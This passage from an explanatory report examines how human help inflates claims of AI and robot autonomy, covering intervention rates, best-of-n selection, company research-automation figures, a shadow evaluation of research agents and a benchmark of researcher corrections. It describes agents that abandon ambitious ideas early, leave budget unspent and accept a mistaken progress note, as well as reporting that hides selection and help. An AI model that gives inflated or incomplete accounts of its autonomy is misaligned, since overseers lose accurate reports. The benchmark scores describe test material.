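More recently, Luo, Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test with a real robot arm on five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and routing a two-branch cable. For each task, they gave the robot 20 demonstrations and then let it practice while a person made corrections. They then tested the finished policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) in 60 attempts per task with no human intervention. It succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task. The lowest success rate was for inserting a plug, with 55 successes in 60 attempts (95% confidence interval about 82% to 96%).

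These scores show that the policies could do the tasks alone from starting positions similar to those in training. Because every method in the comparison used corrections, the scores don't measure how much the corrections contributed. The intervals also cover only the tested policies, and another training run might produce a policy with different scores.

Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a version of their robot without human corrections, and gave it 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30 to compensate. In 100 trials per task, it inserted a memory card 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. The version trained with corrections succeeded in every trial of both tasks. Both versions always succeeded at flipping an object in a pan, a task in which the researchers say it is hard to intervene. Even with one method in one laboratory, help during training can account for anywhere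 from none to all of a robot's success, depending on the task.

A method's score without human help also varies between laboratories. HIL-SERL reached 100% on nearly all tasks in the original study, but averaged 84% when Lin and colleagues ran it on five other tasks and 5% when Luo, Wang and colleagues ran it on theirs. The tasks and operators differed, and the training times probably did too. A score from a withdrawal test therefore applies to a particular trained policy, and a developer who adopts the same method will need to run the test again.

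### Why a falling intervention count is weak evidence

Developers often report that people intervened less as training went on. *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people share control of several robots, cut its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of further training. The paper treats this as evidence that the robots relied less on people. The learner may well have improved, but the rate could also have fallen because the supervisor became tired or more lenient, or because the tasks became easier.

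If the supervisor steps in only when an attempt is going wrong, the intervention rate is the share of attempts that go wrong multiplied by the share of those that the supervisor catches. In this invented example, the rate falls from 36% to 24% for three different reasons.

| | Attempts going wrong | Share caught | Intervention rate | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 90% | 36% | 4% |
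| Later, with a better learner | 27% | 90% | 24% | 3% |
| Later, with a tired supervisor | 40% | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Later, with easier tasks | 27% | 90% | 24% | 3% |

The evaluator can check whether the supervisor has become tired or lenient by having someone else score every attempt, which would reveal any increase in missed failures. The evaluator can also save an early version of the learner and mix it into a later session without telling the supervisor. If the supervisor intervenes less often than they first did with that version on the same tasks, the supervisor has changed.

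An evaluator can't tell from missed failures whether the learner improved or the tasks got easier. To check whether the tasks got easier, the evaluator runs the early version of the learner without help on both the original and later tasks. If it does better on the later tasks, they are easier. To check whether the learner improved, the evaluator tests the early and late versions without help on the same new tasks.

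In some studies, the fall in human help is partly a result of the procedure. The HIL-SERL operators deliberately intervened less as the robot improved. In Ask-AC, each answered question trained the learner not to ask in that situation again. Liu and colleagues found that this made the learner miss situations where it still needed help, so they added a second component that encouraged it to ask.

The count also depends on who is supervising. *I3L* (2026) had three operators with different levels of experience train a robot arm to hang up mugs, in three rounds of 25 attempts each. In the first round, they controlled the robot for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. By the end, their cumulative shares had fallen to 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. The 18-point gap between operators in the first round was larger than any of these falls, so a change of operator partway through could easily have hidden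 or exaggerated the improvement.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had made little progress over the last several steps, but its latest action was about equally good whether or not they intervened. A robot that learned to move faster might therefore attract fewer interventions without making fewer mistakes. The finding comes from only 24 training runs, all in simulation.

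One experiment in *ReF-HIL* compares intervention rates with unassisted success. Luo, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of their method on the cable task, one with an extra penalty for departing from a policy learned from human data. Interventions fell at a similar pace early on. After about 70 minutes, the version without the penalty succeeded unaided in 90% of attempts, and the version with the penalty in 45%. The version with the penalty still had human help on 11.3% of steps, which seems low given its success rate. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

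Programs can also take over the supervisor's job, as the second language model did in *ConformalNL2LTL*. Lin and colleagues report a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL on the same tasks, but their system also had two automated controllers. One steered the arm back to a demonstrated path, and the other carried out programmed movements.

### When the collection contains the human's answers

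In *active learning*, the learner chooses which items a person should label and then trains on the answers. Law firms use it to review documents. A company in a lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, which can mean searching far more files than its lawyers could read. The lawyers label some of the files, and a classifier learns from the labels and selects more files for the lawyers to read.

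Suppose the company has 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. The classifier selects the 2,000 that seem most likely to be relevant, and the lawyers read them and find 800 relevant ones. The classifier then labels the remaining 8,000 by itself and finds 100 of the 200 relevant documents. Together, the lawyers and the classifier find 900 relevant documents, or 90%, but the lawyers confirmed 800 of them by reading, so the 90% isn't the classifier's own score.

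Scoring the classifier only on the documents that the lawyers didn't read still misstates its performance. It found only 50% of the relevant documents in that set, but this figure is too low because the set contained the documents that had looked least relevant. If the lawyers had instead been sent the documents whose relevance was most uncertain to the classifier, the rest would have been easier than average and its score on them too high.

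The evaluator therefore has to set aside a random sample before the review starts. The classifier must not train on this sample or select documents from it, and the lawyers who label it shouldn't see the classifier's predictions, which might influence them. Suppose the classifier finds 90% of relevant documents of the kind it sent to the lawyers and 50% of the kind it left behind. Because 80% of the relevant documents are of the first kind, it would find about 82% of the relevant documents in the sample. The company needs this figure if it wants to use the classifier on similar documents without lawyers.

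The classifier also helped by choosing what the lawyers read, since a random 2,000 documents would have contained only about 200 relevant ones. For the lawsuit, it matters how many relevant documents the whole review finds, not who finds them. The lawyers don't know the total, but they can estimate it by reading a random sample of the remaining 8,000 documents. If 10 out of 400 are relevant, then probably about 200 of the 8,000 are, and the lawyers' own reading has found about 80% of the total. With a sample of this size, the 95% interval for that share is about 69% to 88%.

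## Judging published claims that a system worked on its own

The methods described so far need access to the learner, or at least to its logs. Someone who reads that an AI system completed a research project "autonomously" usually has only the report and can't rerun anything. That reader can still ask what people did before, during and after the runs. Much of this human work never appears as a request for help.

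### Help that nobody counts

People often help before a run starts. Someone chooses the task, and may choose one the system is likely to manage. A developer who tested the learner in the running example only on cases like the 600 it keeps could truthfully report 90% instead of 70%. Someone also writes the instructions, which made a large difference to Codex's results on HiL-Bench. A person who rewrites a prompt after watching it fail passes what they learned on to the system.

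People can also help during and after the run. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks once each and would complete 30 alone. A person stops 40 runs that are going badly and leaves them out of the results, then repairs 12 of the 30 wrong outputs that remain. A lenient grader accepts half of the other 18.

| What people did | Successes | Tasks counted | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 100 | 30% |
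| Stopped 40 bad runs | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Also repaired 12 outputs | 42 | 60 | 70% |
| Also accepted 9 wrong outputs | 51 | 60 | 85% |

The system never asked a question, and its transcripts would contain no advice.

### Picking the best attempt

A person can also run the system several times on each task and keep the best result. If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

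$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A system that succeeds in 30% of runs produces at least one good result in 83% of tasks (1 − 0.7⁵) if it gets five attempts at each. If a person picks that result each time, their selection alone raises the system's apparent success rate by 53 percentage points.

The 83% assumes that every task is equally hard for the system. If some tasks are easier than others, extra attempts help less.

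| Chance of success in one run | Average single run | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 83% |
| 50% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 30% | 69% |
| 100% on three tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% |

The person must also recognize a good result. If they miss it in a fifth of the tasks that have one, the 83% falls to 67%. If they pick at random, it falls to 30%. HiL-Bench's pass@3 uses the same calculation with three attempts and assumes the judge never makes a mistake. When a program picks the result without seeing the answer key, the picking is part of the system, so the higher score is fair as long as the report also gives the cost of all five runs.

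The number of attempts matters even more when a developer announces a single success. A system that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where they discuss AI-written papers that developers submit to conferences. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

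Repeated submission also selects for lucky reviews. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent a set of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Two earlier claims about AI-written papers show how disclosure helps readers judge such claims. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Because they disclosed the number of submissions, readers can calculate a success rate of one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%. In the same year, a major language conference accepted a paper produced by another system, Zochi. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees, so the acceptance was a joint result of people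 and the system, although the system may well have done the research.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still choose what to work on, decide which ideas and results to follow up, and control whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. A system could meet this definition even if a person chose every task, wrote every instruction and judged every result. The claim is mainly about the size of the tasks the system can carry out, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a claim of independence.

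OpenAI also measured some of the help. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours involved at least one intervention.

The figure covers only successes, so it doesn't mean that agents can do nearly half of such tasks alone. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 33 of them with an intervention. The agents then finished 27 tasks unaided, which is 45% of the successes but 27% of all the tasks. They might have scored higher than 27% working alone, because some of the tasks with an intervention might have succeeded without it.

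OpenAI doesn't define an intervention in the post. Approving a plan and rewriting the code might both count as one, and a task with ten corrections counts the same as a task with one. The results cover only tasks where the classifier could find a clear outcome, which probably excludes much of the open-ended research where human judgment matters most. Researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, so the success rates may not apply to the work they kept for themselves.

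Other figures in the post measure activity. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to that total. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but it is weak evidence because a decision takes few words whether a person or an agent makes it.

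Some claims come with even less to check. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on the models' safety and capabilities doesn't mention this contribution.

### Anthropic's 26%

Eleven days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic published an index by which its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The table follows the description in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

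| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Write the prompt and supervise | 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing | None |

The 64% is what remains when the 26% is subtracted from the share at AL3 or above, which Anthropic puts at over 90%.

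At AL4, Claude still "leads" even if a person chooses the problem, watches the work and corrects it. The definition also allows Claude to do most of a task while a person does the part that decides whether it succeeds. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same work as "driven by" Claude, which readers could easily take to mean that nobody was supervising.

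Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Such records can miss help that people give in conversation. The ratings may also be too generous, and even a modest error rate would matter. If Claude really led 15% of the work and the rater wrongly counted 13% of the rest as led by Claude, the index would show 26%.

The February figure makes such a large error less likely. A rater that wrongly promoted 13% of the work would have reported about 13% in February, but Anthropic found less than 1%. This argument assumes that the rating method stayed the same, and borderline cases may be more common now that Claude does more of each task. Anthropic could settle this by asking outside reviewers to rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings.

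An earlier Anthropic measure had similar problems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey of how the company's staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's section on AI research and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

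Outside reviewers with access to internal data can do better. METR published a review of Anthropic in November 2026, after examining the company's data and interviewing staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These findings are compatible because the speed of development measures what people and AI achieve together. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, which makes METR's work harder for others to check.

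The companies' own figures are still useful. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect how much AI research companies have actually automated. They propose tracking several measures, including capital's share of spending on AI research. This share doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of who led a task, but it would also rise if a company bought more computers for the same researchers to use.

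### Two papers and their original authors

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research directly and recorded what people did. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for experiments, and web access. It couldn't look up the papers' findings because they weren't online. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

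The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after small, inconclusive tests, then built papers around negative results. Both finished with more than half their credit for model calls unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.

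The paper's summary that the agents did all the engineering "without human help" needs a small qualification, because people intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a clearer rewrite. The bug was outside the model, but it would have stopped a user who had no engineer to fix it. People also set up the repository and supplied login details.

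This help cannot explain the rejections, because a bug fix, more time and a rewrite would all be more likely to raise a grade than to lower it. Uncounted help weakens a claim that a system succeeded, but it makes a failure stronger evidence that the system could not do the task on its own.

The reviewers could also have been too harsh, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that other experts can judge them. The agents also had another copy of the model review the finished PDF, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. This gives some support to the human reviewers' grades, though a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same result.

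The sample is also only two papers. If such agents wrote acceptable papers 60% of the time, both would still fail 16% of the time. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same failures. The companies have since released stronger models, so the result describes agents of mid-2026.

### The moments when a researcher stepped in

The agents in the shadow evaluation had nobody to redirect them when an idea failed. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied projects where senior researchers repeatedly redirected the agents. Their agents worked for about six months on 26 computational projects in six fields, including robotics, applied mathematics and biological imaging. The agents could keep experiments going for weeks or months, but senior researchers checked the projects several times a day for stalled or misdirected work.

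In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent planned to try a larger model. The senior researcher told the agent to keep the small model and find suitable tasks. An audit later found that the scoring program had never extracted the model's answers, so a larger model would have run into the same fault.

Sun and colleagues turned 248 such moments into test questions. In each, the model being tested chooses between the agent's original plan and a corrected plan, usually with the project's files as they stood before the correction. The corrected plan counts as the right answer, so guessing scores 50%. These are the scores at medium reasoning effort.

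| Who chose | With the project's files | With the two plans only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4% | – |

Every model did worse with the files, which contain the original agent's explanations, including mistaken ones. In the coding project, Claude Opus 5 accepted a claim in a progress note that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. Asking the models to reconsider didn't reliably help. Across the five models, a first review corrected 422 answers but made 302 correct ones wrong, and a second corrected 264 but made 305 wrong.

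Models can score below 50% on this benchmark without being worse than chance at choosing research plans. Every question comes from a moment when a language model had already proposed the rejected plan, so a model that reasons in a similar way will tend to pick it again. Sun and colleagues also kept almost exclusively questions on which the models' answers varied, which removed decisions that all the models get right. They excluded corrections that they couldn't link to an error by the agent, so the set probably leaves out cases where the senior researcher was wrong. We therefore can't use the benchmark to estimate how often an agent needs correcting.

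The corrected plans also benefit from hindsight, because another model, Grok 4.6, wrote them from the researcher's intervention and the work that followed it. In the coding project, the corrected plan includes repairing the scoring program, although the fault was found only in the later audit. The test may therefore overstate how good the researcher's original plan was.

The human score of 73.4% is itself a human-AI team score, because the thirteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who answered the questions had an AI assistant available.

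Even so, the study shows that human judgment can take up only a small part of a project's record. The 248 cases average between nine and ten per project. A correction of a few sentences may redirect weeks of experiments, just as single steps rescued some CowPilot tasks. A report that an agent "ran for two months" should therefore include how many times someone changed its direction and what they told it.

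### Driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars faced the same problem years earlier. Rules that California adopted in 2014 required companies testing cars with a safety driver to report *disengagements* every year. A disengagement occurred when the car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the driver had to take over immediately for safety.

Companies testing self-driving cars had to decide for themselves which driver takeovers had been necessary for safety. In its first report, Google listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, about one every 1,200 miles. The technology had failed in 272 of them, and the driver had taken over for safety in the other 69. Using a simulator, Google estimated that the car would have hit something in 13 of those 69 cases if the driver hadn't acted. But Google acknowledged that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times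 a year, mostly for routine reasons.

Another company might have counted more takeovers for identical driving, because its drivers were more cautious or because it had no simulator to rule any out. Companies also chose their own test routes, and a mile on an empty highway counted the same as a mile in central San Francisco. A company could improve its miles per disengagement by moving to easier roads, without changing its software. Readers who ranked companies by this rate were comparing routes, drivers and counting rules as well as cars.

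A car with nobody inside can still get help from a remote worker, who might tell it how to pass a blocked lane. This isn't a disengagement under the 2014 definition if the car stays in autonomous mode. In November 2023, Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, said its staff were remotely assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time. It also confirmed that a car received help about once every four or five miles. A reader needs both figures because the help looks much rarer when measured by time than by distance. It would also help to know what a car would have done without an answer, since one that waits safely needs very different supervision from one that drives on into danger.

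### A reporting form

A developer can give readers most of what they need in a six-line form. The last column shows the form filled in for the running example, with invented details where the earlier sections gave none.

| Entry | What to report | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Solo score | Result on every task with no help available | 70% of 1,000 cases |
| Team score | Result on the same tasks with the helper | 92% |
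| Baselines | Matched random asking, always-ask, and the helper alone | 80%, 95% and 95% |
| Help log | Requests, interruptions, steps and minutes of help, and what the helper supplied; repairs to outputs | 400 takeovers, 800 minutes, no interruptions or repairs |
| Helper | Who or what helped, what they knew, and how often they were right | One trained person without the answer key, right on 95% of the handed-over cases |
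| Selection rule | Who chose the tasks and wrote the instructions; how many runs per task; which runs the results leave out; who picked and graded the outputs | Random sample of cases, instructions fixed beforehand, one run each, none left out, graded against the answer key |

A reader can also fill in the form for someone else's claim. If the solo score is missing, the reader can treat the headline figure as a team score until the developer shows otherwise. If the selection rule is missing, the reader can ask how many attempts each published result was chosen from, which the developer should be able to answer without rerunning anything.
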